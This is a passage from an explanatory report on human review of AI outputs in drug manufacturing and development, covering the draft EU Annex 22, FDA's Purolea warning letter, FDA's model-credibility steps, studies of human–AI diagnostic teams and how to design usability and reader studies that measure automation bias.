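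Figures on her unaided work would not be enough to show how often she catches the model's errors, because the vials that a model misses may be harder than average and she now sees the word "accept" before she decides. The firm would need to test her with the model running, on vials with known faults that the model wrongly passes. If she catches all 30 faults in such a test, her true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, she would have to catch about 300 in a row. Clause 5.2 requires the model's test set to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. No clause sets this condition for the operator or requires a test of the human–AI pair, although the voluntary principle 8 of the FDA–EMA list calls for one.

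Drug manufacturers already test people and processes together in aseptic process simulations, in which operators run a sterile filling line with a growth medium in place of the drug and carry out all the usual interventions. The result depends on the combination of the room, the equipment and the operators' technique. Drapeau, who has spent much of his career on such simulations, proposes testing AI systems together with the people who use them. A firm would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and would reassess that qualification whenever the person, version or task changed. He would also test the reviewer with specific failures, such as a fabricated reference or a materially altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He reports no trial of this proposal.

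Human approval is most reliable when the operator has her own evidence. If she weighs every vial, her decision depends largely on the measured weight, and the model's verdict has little influence on it. The phrase "review and/or test" in clause 10.5 allows this, but it also allows her to glance at the same image that misled the model. Approval is least reliable when an output can be wrong and still look reasonable, as quality staff at one European company found after approving an incident classifier's ratings for a site that was new to the classifier.

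### Generative AI and the unfinished text

Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", even if a person carefully checks the output. The same applies to models that keep learning during use and to models that might give different outputs for the same input. Companies may use generative AI in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for making sure that the outputs suit the intended use.

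The only reason that PIC/S gives is the variability of the output. Drapeau thinks that this is the lesser problem, since drug makers routinely control variable processes, people included. He points to four of the draft's own controls that a language model from an outside vendor would struggle to meet:

- The manufacturer cannot prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
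- When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is simply more output, which may not reflect how the answer came about.
- A high probability for the next word is not a high probability that the statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold has nothing dependable to work with.
- The vendor can change the model without the manufacturer's knowledge, which defeats change control.

The last three would also make a reviewer's job harder. The system would give her a fluent justification but no usable indication of how uncertain its output is, and it may have changed since she learned how it behaves.

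The consultation closed on October 7, 2025. At a meeting in February, EMA (2026) told industry representatives that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. Trade associations at the meeting asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position and passed the request on to the drafters. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* had already suggested that the annex make clear that quality risk management, the established GMP method for weighing hazards, also applies to AI.

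By May the inspectors' position had loosened. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs their working group at EMA, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafters had to decide whether to adjust the text. If they did, the text would distinguish models by how they affect product quality and patient safety and how a firm can reduce the risks, rather than by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic.

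EMA held a workshop on this on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open first day for experts and a closed second day for the drafting group. Its main subject was guardrails, meaning technical measures that prevent, detect or contain bad outputs. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's event page, lists the questions for the experts. They include what level and form of human oversight a firm still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

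These are the right questions, but it matters who answered them. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), the five people who lead the six topics all come from industry or professional bodies. The academics and regulators EMA also invited could respond in the discussions. Human oversight gets 35 minutes, plus 20 for discussion. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report.

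Drapeau infers from the event that the ban may not survive, since regulators would be unlikely to spend two days gathering evidence about a technology they did not intend to reconsider. EMA was more guarded, saying it was still considering the implications of the consultation. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft as of November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors' work plan gives them until the end of December to send the Commission a final text. The Commission would then have to publish it, so manufacturers may still have only the draft at the start of 2027, even if the inspectors meet their deadline.

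### The Purolea warning letter

US drug manufacturers already have a binding duty of human approval that is not specific to AI. Under section 211.22(c) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer's quality unit is responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. This duty applies whether an employee, a consultant or a computer program wrote the document.

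FDA applied this rule to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Investigators inspected the factory from October 28 to 30, 2025, and learned that the firm relied on AI agents to help it comply with FDA's regulations. According to FDA's warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agents had created drug product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. These documents set out the requirements for a product and how staff must make and check each batch. The firm had not reviewed them to ensure that they were accurate and complied with GMP, and FDA called that failure a violation of 211.22(c).

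The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first carrying out process validation. When they pointed this out, the owner said she had not known it was legally required because the AI agent had never told her. FDA recorded this as overreliance on AI. Regulators use that term broadly, and here it meant that the owner had relied on the software instead of knowing the law herself.

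Purolea had stopped production by the time FDA sent the letter. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, FDA requires that "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before it seeks to resolve its status with the agency.

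A demand in a warning letter binds only the firm that receives it, but Michael Davis of FDA's drug centre has since stated this one in general terms. National Law Review quotes him referring to an "expert" representative, where the letter has an "authorized" one, and he wants the output cleared before anyone acts on it. The wording matters because a firm can authorise anybody, and an expert would presumably have known about process validation.

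How much review satisfies FDA is still unclear. An article in National Law Review suggests that the amount could shrink as a tool's validated reliability grows, which would resemble the trade-off between testing and review in Annex 22. But FDA's wording covers "any output" and makes no allowance for testing, and the article points out that quality staff who may be held responsible for a violation have little reason to review less. If an agent produces hundreds of recommendations a week, a firm could comply by having one officer click through them all. Neither FDA nor the European drafters ask how many errors that officer would miss.

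The Purolea case is weak evidence about AI, because the firm had so many other problems that it would very likely have received a warning letter even if its owner had written every procedure herself. FDA describes insects, filth and leaves inside the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The firm released finished products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, some of which carried a risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without ever establishing that they were reliable. The quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs.

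FDA also does not identify a specific mistake in the AI-written documents, so nobody outside the firm and the agency can tell whether they were flawed as well as unchecked. The letter shows that FDA will enforce the duty to review, but not how much that review helps in practice. A quality unit that knew no more about process validation than the owner did could have read every page the agents produced and approved them all.

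## What a multidisciplinary team does at each step

FDA's most detailed description of the work behind a credible model is in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions. FDA divides the work into seven steps, from defining a question to deciding whether the model is good enough to help answer it. The guidance does not cover drug discovery, nor does it cover uses such as drafting a submission, provided those uses do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

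FDA issued the guidance on January 7, 2025, and the US health department's online database lists it as a draft. In July 2026 the agency's drug centre added to its agenda another planned document on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Sponsors have one final text, the international guideline ICH M15 on model-informed drug development, adopted in January 2026. It covers AI models and sets expectations for verifying and validating them (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences*).

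FDA does not assign professions to the seven steps. It says only that judging a model's risk takes subject matter expertise, both the sponsor's and its own, so a sponsor has to infer from each task whom it needs. FDA's hypothetical Drug A is a good example to work through. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, which the sponsor wants a model to predict.

### Steps 1 and 2: the question and the model's role

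In step 1 the sponsor defines the question. For Drug A, the question is which patients have a low enough risk to go without inpatient monitoring. A safety physician has to say what "low enough" means, how soon the reaction starts and how quickly a patient needs treatment. Without this advice, a data scientist might train the model to predict any reaction within 30 days because the database records that, even though the decision depends on the first day.

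In step 2, the team defines the context of use, which covers what the model predicts, how staff will use the output, and what other evidence they will consider. This requires someone who knows how the trial runs. A trial coordinator might point out that the central laboratory returns some values a day late, after staff have already decided whether to send the participant home. Without her, the team could build a model that is accurate but that hospitals can't use in time for that decision.

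### Step 3: model risk

Model risk combines two factors that the sponsor rates separately, and it rises with either one. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The risk rating applies to a particular use, so the same model can be high-risk in one trial and low-risk in another.

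For Drug A, FDA rates both the model's influence and the consequence of a mistake as high, since the model alone decides and a mistake could be fatal. For the cameras that check vials of Drug B, the consequence is also high, but the manufacturer's separate measurements of each batch make the model's influence low and its risk medium. FDA expects more testing and documentation for riskier models.

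FDA gives no version of Drug A in which anyone else has a say. By analogy with Drug B, the ratings might look like this, though only the first row is FDA's own:

| Who or what decides | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | High | High | High |
| An investigator confirms the model's answer from the same laboratory values | Still high in practice | High | High |
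| The model, plus a blood test a few hours after dosing | Lower | High | Medium at best |
| An investigator examines the participant before seeing the output, and both must agree to send them home | Lower | High | Medium at best |

The consequence stays high throughout because FDA wants sponsors to rate it regardless of how they use the model. The second row is the most worrying because an investigator who looks at the same numbers as the model, and already sees its answer, signs off but adds very little evidence. A sponsor could still claim on paper that the model no longer decides alone.

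An independent check can catch some of a model's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and the model wrongly classifies 4 of them as low-risk. An investigator working alone would miss 5 of the 20. If the investigator's errors are independent of the model's, both miss only 1, so requiring both to judge a participant low-risk before sending that person home keeps the other 3 in hospital. If the investigator misses the same 4 people as the model, perhaps because those participants' laboratory values look normal, all 4 still go home.

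The check also keeps more people in hospital unnecessarily. Suppose the model would send home 80% (784) of the 980 participants who would be fine, and the investigator would send home 70%. If both must agree, about 549 go home, so about 235 more people spend an unnecessary night in hospital than if the model decided alone. Whether 3 reactions justify those extra nights is a clinical and ethical judgement that improving the model cannot settle.

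### Steps 4 to 7: from the test plan to the verdict

Step 4, the plan for establishing credibility, needs the widest range of people. The data scientist describes the model, its features and its training. Without a data scientist, a group of physicians might report the model's performance on the same data they used to tune it, which would overstate how well it performs on new data.

Here the physician mainly helps with the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. In the earlier trials of Drug A everyone stayed in hospital, so staff may have treated some reactions at the first sign and recorded them as mild. A model trained on those records could learn that such participants are safe at home, when in fact hospital care kept them safe. Someone who remembers how the trials ran would suspect this, but the data contain only a record of a mild event.

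A statistician keeps the test data independent, for example by taking them from a different trial or health system, as FDA suggests. She also supplies the confidence intervals that FDA wants on every performance estimate. Without a statistician, a team might report 100% sensitivity from a test with only 20 reactions, although the true miss rate could still be about 14%.

If a human is in the loop, FDA wants the evaluation to consider the performance of the human–AI team, so the multidisciplinary team needs someone who can design tests with users. A sponsor that adds an investigator to reduce the model's influence therefore also needs to test how the investigator and the model perform together.

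In step 5, the team carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with FDA. If the result is disappointing, the team may be tempted to adjust the model and run it again on the same test data. A statistician or data manager who controls access to those data can prevent this.

In step 6 the sponsor writes up the results and any deviations from the plan, and either submits the report or keeps it for inspection. Quality and regulatory staff know what counts as a deviation. An engineer might drop one hospital's records because its laboratory used different units, and see this as routine data cleaning. Unless a quality officer asks about it, the exclusion might be recorded only in the code. Once a product is on the market, poor records can also be a legal problem. Crowell & Moring write that under the EU's revised product liability directive, courts will presume a defect if the manufacturer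 cannot explain how an AI system reached an output.

In step 7, the team decides whether the model is credible enough for its risk. If it isn't, FDA offers five options: add other evidence so that the model has less influence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. Engineers working alone will probably choose more data or a different model. If most reactions to the drug begin within six hours, a physician might propose keeping every patient in hospital for that time, and the sponsor may then need no model.

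### Failures that domain knowledge could have caught

The best-known failures are now several years old. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external test of a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The test used the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but Wong's group found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

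Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. An intensive care physician would probably have asked at step 1 how many alerts would be for patients whom staff were not already treating.

Also in 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed machine-learning models built to detect COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They examined 62 papers in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. Since the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from children. Other developers used public collections assembled from older ones, so the same image could appear in both the training and the test data.

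A radiologist would recognise a small child's chest at once, but a careful data scientist could find the duplicates without a doctor's help. Neither study compared teams with and without domain experts, so although a mixed team might have caught these errors, the studies cannot show that it would have.

The more recent Purolea case, from 2025 and 2026, also centered on missing knowledge, but it concerns a firm that used AI, and no development team was involved.

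### Do mixed teams do better?

FDA's draft cites no controlled comparison of mixed and single-discipline development teams, and there may not be one. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give both kinds of team the same trial data with planted flaws, such as patients who appear twice under different numbers, and count how many flaws each team finds.

The closest evidence comes from groups that review individual cases. These groups answer the same kind of question repeatedly, and researchers can score every answer, whereas a development team spends months on one model. We can therefore learn little from review groups about whether a toxicologist improves a data science team.

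Hospitals routinely use teams to review cases, for example at tumour boards, where several specialists discuss a cancer patient. Yet as late as 2019, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* found little research on whether group approaches make diagnosis more accurate.

Larger studies have since combined people's judgements with those of models. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians on an online platform had given for 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models and merged the models' lists with the physicians'. Each diagnosis scored 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the researchers weighted each source by its accuracy on a separate set of cases.

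Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five combined beat 85% of physicians. Adding physicians still helped, because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, and newer ones may leave physicians less to correct.

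The study combined answers from physicians and software by calculation, without any discussion. All the human participants were physicians, so the useful diversity was between people and software. The study therefore provides no evidence that discussion among different professions leads to better decisions.

### A second person as tiebreaker

How a group combines its judgements also affects the result. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two arrangements in *Beyond AI advice*. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. The comparison covered ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to fake news and hotel reviews.

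The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate overall because the AI was correct in 77% of cases.

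If everyone's errors are independent, and each person has accuracy *h* and the AI has accuracy *a*, the arrangement is correct with probability *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*. The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both correct. The second and third cover cases in which only the first person or only the AI is correct, respectively, and the tiebreaker chooses correctly.

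For the 980 participants in the Drug A example who would be fine, *h* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.8, so the tiebreaker arrangement would send home about 0.83 of them, or 809 people, which is more than the model alone would. Among the 20 who would have the reaction, it would wrongly send home about 3, compared with 4 for the model alone and 1 if the model and the investigator must agree. The tiebreaker is therefore more accurate than the agreement rule but less safe. A sponsor that compared them by accuracy alone would choose the tiebreaker, which is the wrong choice for a drug with a potentially fatal reaction.

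The second person also has to be competent. People working alone were correct only 51% of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, and in that dataset the tiebreaker arrangement lost three comparisons to AI advice with explanations. Across four datasets, it won 11 of 16 such comparisons. With dermatologists, it gained 3 percentage points, while AI advice with explanations was no better than advice without them.

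Berger and colleagues simulated the arrangement by pairing answers that people had already given, so no one in the data served as a tiebreaker. A physician who knows that her colleague and the software disagree may judge differently from one who sees an ordinary case. Simulation is common in this field. For instance, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) used virtual groups of general practitioners in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*.

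Independent judgment is also hard to achieve in a team. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, simulated committees that voted without AI were 70.5% accurate, compared with 67.8% for individuals. Fully independent errors would have given 75.6%, so the committees achieved only about a third of the possible gain. When participants had AI help during the task, a score for shared errors fell from 47 to 26, and voting helped more. This is only one experiment, and a model with a consistent flaw could well lead everyone into the same mistakes.

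### What a team costs

Involving more people takes more time. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, and each disagreement required a second person. In the Drug A example, about 380 of the 1,000 participants would need another investigator's opinion on the day of dosing. Berger's group suggests saving senior staff for the second person's role because they see only a minority of cases there and raise accuracy the most. Development teams also face delays because FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the model's risk and the test plan with the agency before running any tests.

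Shared work can also leave nobody in charge. FDA's drug centre used to have a steering committee, a policy working group and a community of practice for AI. In 2024 it set up a single council to take over their work and make decisions, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Two years later, after several senior officials had left, Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as the drug centre's contact, said it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide AI efforts, as quoted by Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*.

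Thomas Carganico of the consultancy PQE Group says in R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* that the drug company always remains responsible for errors, even when an outside vendor supplied the tool. That makes the company answerable to FDA but does not establish which member of the team should have caught the error. A physician may assume that the statistician checked the labels, while the statistician assumes the physician did.

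The least visible drawback is deference to the technical member. A physician who cannot read the code has little choice but to believe a data scientist who tells her that the test data are independent. She may then drop a justified doubt about two trials that recruited the same patients. This resembles over-reliance on a model, but here she relies on a colleague. It would help to have members write down their objections before the meeting, because people who hear each other's views first tend to follow them. Berger's group keeps judgements separate for the same reason. Another remedy is to give the domain expert a decision of her own, as the draft Annex 22 does by making the process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria.

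All of this assumes that experts will be available. Carganico wants an "expert in the loop", someone who can read the data, to validate every output. He also notes that these experts often gained their experience over decades, before laboratories had AI. If software takes over the entry-level work, the next generation may never get that practice.

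## Human-centred design and testing the person with the model

A well-chosen team can still build a tool that its users misread. Human-centred design is the standard way to find such problems before they harm anyone. It is an engineering method that produces evidence about whether particular people can do particular tasks with a tool. The ethical aim in the first of the joint FDA and EMA principles is still needed, because a very usable tool can serve a bad purpose.

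ISO 9241-210, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), is the general standard for human-centred design. It covers interactive computer systems throughout their life cycle. driftsys' *ISO-9241-210*, a short online summary, lists four activities: understand the context of use, specify what users require, produce designs and evaluate them against the requirements. Designers use "context of use" to mean the users, their tasks and their surroundings, but in FDA's guidance on AI for drugs it means the model's role and scope.

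Medical device makers have their own usability standard, IEC 62366, and detailed advice in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). FDA revised that guidance in August 2026, but the process is largely unchanged, according to the consultancy Research Collective. The guidance isn't binding, even on device makers, and software used only inside a drug company's safety department would rarely count as a device. But the joint principles ask developers to assess human–AI interactions and don't explain how, and drug companies can borrow the device makers' detailed method.

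### Designing a tool for side-effect reports

Suppose a drug company builds a tool that proposes a label of "serious" or "non-serious" for each incoming side-effect report, which a safety scientist accepts or overrides. Regulators call a reaction serious if it kills or threatens life, puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is medically important in some other way. A violent headache that soon passes is severe but usually non-serious. In the EU, the company has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one, so labelling a serious case non-serious could delay the report by more than two months.

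Designers start by describing the users and their setting. Some users may be pharmacists with years of experience, and others contract staff who joined last month. They may work through machine-translated reports under a daily quota, with frequent interruptions. The FDA treats users as separate groups when differences in their characteristics or tasks would affect how they use the product, so the staff who process reports and the physicians who review them would probably count as two groups.

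The designers then break the work into tasks and ask how each could go wrong. FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, could cause harm, and does not come solely from a device failure. Accepting a wrong label fits this definition if the company expected the scientist to catch it. The company therefore has to write down what it expects her to catch, because "the user reviews the output" is too vague to test. For this tool, the list might include:

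| Task | Possible use error | Consequence | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Reads only the sentence that the tool highlights and misses a hospital stay | Serious case joins the slow queue | Yes |
| Judge the label | Accepts a wrong "non-serious" label | Serious case joins the slow queue | Yes |
| Judge the label | Overrides a correct "non-serious" label because the symptoms sound severe | Minor cases fill the urgent queue | Yes, since the same task can go wrong in the other direction |
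| Record the decision | Presses Enter while the tool's label is preselected | Nobody has really reviewed the case | Yes |
| Print a copy for the file | Prints the wrong page | Someone prints it again | No |

A critical task is one where a mistake could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. FDA ranks tasks by the severity of the harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate. It suggests that an experienced user, a design engineer and a human factors specialist list the tasks together. Use errors often still surprise the analysts, so the designers also have to watch people work.

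Early versions can be crude. A scientist might think aloud as she goes through a mock-up of the screen, and the designers might discover that she reads the model's confidence score of 62% as the severity of the reaction. They can fix that in an afternoon, but if they discovered it in the final test, they would have to redesign the screen and test again.

FDA prefers to address use errors by changing the design, for example by removing the preselected label. Protective measures, such as a warning when a "non-serious" report mentions a hospital, come second. Training and written instructions come last because people forget them or don't have them at hand. By this ranking, the awareness of automation bias that the EU AI Act requires is the weakest kind of remedy. FDA also counts automating error-prone functions as safe design, but with AI this can replace one use error with another. For example,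 a scientist who no longer forgets a criterion may accept a label that doesn't account for it.

For the final test, FDA wants representative users, the finished interface, realistic conditions and every critical task. It recommends at least 15 people from each user group, so this company would need 30 for its two groups. Participants should get the same training as real users, followed by a gap long enough to forget some of it. They work without help and without thinking aloud. The company defines success in advance and judges it by what people do. If two people overlook a hospital stay and the company proposes more training, FDA wants data showing that the extra training works.

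The manufacturer's employees normally cannot take part in the testing, except in rare cases where all the users are employees. An in-house safety tool may be such a case, but the company could at least exclude anyone who helped build it.

FDA also advises testing rare scenarios in which a use error could do serious harm. An obvious example for an AI tool is a plausible but wrong label. If the model is 95% accurate and each participant reads 20 reports, participants will see one wrong label on average, and some may see none, so the company has to select reports that the model gets wrong.

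Fifteen people are enough to expose common design faults but too few to measure error rates. If 10% of users would make a certain mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of showing it at least once. If 2% would make it, the chance is only 26%.

### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

The label in this example has only two values, so overriding a wrong label always produces the right one. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong labels that scientists override, and *r* the share of its correct labels that they override. The accuracy of the human–AI pair is then

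*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Testing the model alone gives the company only *a*, the model's own accuracy. Suppose the first version is 90% accurate, and scientists override 60% of its wrong labels and 2% of its correct ones. Together, the model and scientists are 94.2% accurate. An update raises the model's accuracy to 94%, but its remaining mistakes are subtler and the scientists have become less watchful, so they now catch only 10% of them. If they still override 2% of the correct labels, the combined accuracy falls to 92.7%. The scientists would have to catch about 35% of the new model's mistakes to match the old result.

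### How a reader study measures the pair

In a reader study of the seriousness tool, 12 scientists might read 200 reports twice, once with the model's label and once without. A separate panel would decide the correct labels from the full case files without seeing the model's output.

People who read a report twice may remember it, and they may also get faster or more tired as the study goes on. To keep these effects from favouring one condition, the researchers can split the scientists into two groups:

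| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Reports 1–100 with AI, 101–200 without | Reports 1–100 without AI, 101–200 with |
| Group B | Reports 1–100 without AI, 101–200 with | Reports 1–100 with AI, 101–200 without |

Within each session, half of each group starts with the AI-assisted reports, and everyone reads the reports in random order. The gap between sessions, called the washout period, gives readers time to forget the cases. In imaging studies it is often about four weeks. Readers may remember a striking story about a patient longer than a scan, so a study of written reports might need a longer gap.

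The analysis has to allow for two kinds of variation. Some scientists benefit from the tool more than others, and it helps with some reports more than others. If *R* readers judge *C* cases, the variance of the average benefit is roughly

*p*²/*R* + *q*²/*C* + *e*²/(*RC*),

where *p* is the standard deviation of the benefit between readers, *q* the standard deviation between cases, and *e* that of everything else. Suppose these are 4, 20 and 35 percentage points. With 12 readers and 200 reports, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points. If the researchers wrongly treated the 2,400 paired judgements as independent, they would calculate 1.6 points, and a benefit of 3 points would look firmly established when it could be due to chance. More reports help only up to a point. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 2.3 points, because the study would still have only 12 readers.

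### Designs that hide over-reliance

A sound reader study can show that a tool helps on average but miss the harm it does. Suppose the model labels 190 of the 200 reports correctly. Without AI, a typical scientist is right on 169 of those 190 and on 7 of the 10 that the model gets wrong. With AI, she is right on 184 of the 190 but on only 2 of the 10. Her overall accuracy rises from 88% to 93%, and these figures alone would not show that the tool misled her on half of the model's mistakes. Even if the researchers analyse those 10 reports separately, they have too few to measure the effect well.

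The researchers could include more wrong outputs, say 40, and publish the results for correct and wrong outputs separately. However, if the model is wrong in one case out of five, readers may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the study would underestimate over-reliance. A compromise is to begin with a long run of correct outputs, as in normal use, and place most of the wrong ones later.

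If researchers test reviewers with absurd invented mistakes, such as a "non-serious" label on a report of a death, almost everyone will catch them. The model's own mistakes make a better test because those are the ones reviewers will face.

In a faster design, each reader judges a case alone and then sees the AI output in the same sitting. This needs no washout period and records every change of mind, but it doesn't test how readers perform when the output is visible from the start. Readers who have already committed to an answer may defer less to the AI. A study should therefore show scientists the output from the start if that is how they will see it at work.

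If a study leaves out the unaided reading, the researchers cannot separate automation bias from mistakes the scientists would have made anyway.

### DECIDE-AI and the first use with patients

Reader studies usually take place away from patient care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the next stage, when clinicians first use an AI system, on a small scale, for decisions that affect real patients. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, is a checklist that 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to most studies.

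Under several items, researchers should report how they recruited and trained users, how often users disagreed with the system and why, what errors occurred, how usable the system was and how users' performance changed with experience. Vasey and colleagues treat users as study participants alongside patients, because a tool may work well for experienced clinicians and badly for new ones.

The experts left out two popular topics, users' trust and the interpretability of outputs, because researchers have no generally accepted way to measure either. They also made a comparison group optional, arguing that small early studies rarely have the statistical power to compare effectiveness. That is reasonable for a first trial, but a study can then follow the whole checklist without showing whether the system caused clinicians to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

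DECIDE-AI is only a reporting guideline, so a team that never studied how users learn can satisfy the item on user learning by saying so and giving a reason. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a separate guideline for later trials, CONSORT-AI, covers human–AI interaction, the skills users need and the analysis of errors.

### How often developers report user tests

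The public record contains few user tests of AI devices. In a preprint, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened the public summaries of 1,105 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2021 to 2025. They excluded 586 for lack of relevant evidence and analysed the other 519. Some evidence of usability appeared in 136 summaries, which is 26% of those analysed and 12% of all 1,105. Among those analysed, the share reporting such evidence fell from 36% in 2021 to 16% in 2025.

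Much of this evidence was a statement of compliance with general standards such as IEC 62366, so tests of how clinicians respond to the AI itself are probably even rarer. But the researchers saw only public summaries, and manufacturers may have described user tests in their confidential submissions. The figures are good evidence that outsiders cannot check for user testing, but much weaker evidence that developers didn't do it.

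Published studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, look even worse. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. None reported a human factors method, a usability evaluation, user training or learning curves. On average, the studies covered 85% of the guideline's generic items but only 30% of its AI-specific ones.

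About half of the 19 studies appeared before DECIDE-AI existed. The reviewers also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent, which is a loose criterion. Judging by their titles, several studies seem to have compared algorithms on patients' scans, so there may have been no users to report on. The review is therefore probably stronger evidence that researchers seldom get as far as testing with users than that they report such testing badly.

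There seems to be no comparable count for drug development, and making one would be hard because companies do not publish summaries of the tools they use internally.

Device makers may soon report more human factors information to FDA, which issued final guidance in May 2026 on what they should submit and updated its submission template to match. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, expects this to make human factors a focus of every review. The guidance also gives manufacturers new grounds, such as a simple interface or a long history of use, for leaving out test data.

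### Slow, artificial and soon out of date

Developers can fairly object that these tests take a lot of time. At five minutes per report, the 12 scientists in the example would spend 400 hours reading, and the washout adds a month. Early tests with a mock-up take far less time and let developers fix the most obvious faults. A company could keep the full reader study for tools whose mistakes would be serious and hard to notice later.

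The tests are also artificial. FDA warns that participants in early tests may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, and people who know they are being watched will probably check more thoroughly than they would at the end of a working week. A good result is therefore less convincing than a bad one, because if careful participants accept wrong labels in a quiet room, busy staff are unlikely to do better. Vasey and colleagues accept that even thorough tests before clinical use will miss some problems, and conclude that researchers should continue studying users once the system is in use.

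The complaint about changing models is the hardest to answer. A vendor may release a new version before the study of the old one is finished, and the update example shows that the person and model together can perform worse even when the new model is more accurate. Some results still hold after an update, because people who press Enter on a preselected label will do so whichever model produced it. But the share of wrong outputs that they catch depends on what the mistakes look like, so the company has to measure that share again. It can save time by keeping its bank of reports and retesting mainly on those that the new version gets wrong.

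FDA's device guidance may not prompt such a retest. As Lenz describes it, a manufacturer that modifies a device first asks whether the change affects the interface, the users, the uses, the setting, the training or the labelling. The manufacturer could decide that retraining a model behind the same screen affects none of these, and would then probably have to give FDA only a conclusion and a brief summary.

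Early clinical studies are more flexible. DECIDE-AI allows researchers to change the system during a study if they report each change, when they made it and what happened afterwards. They can then settle on one version for the larger trial. A drug company can similarly keep the tested version in use until it has tested the next one. If it rents a language model, however, the vendor may retire the old version before that testing is finished.

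## How an AI output changes a reviewer's decision

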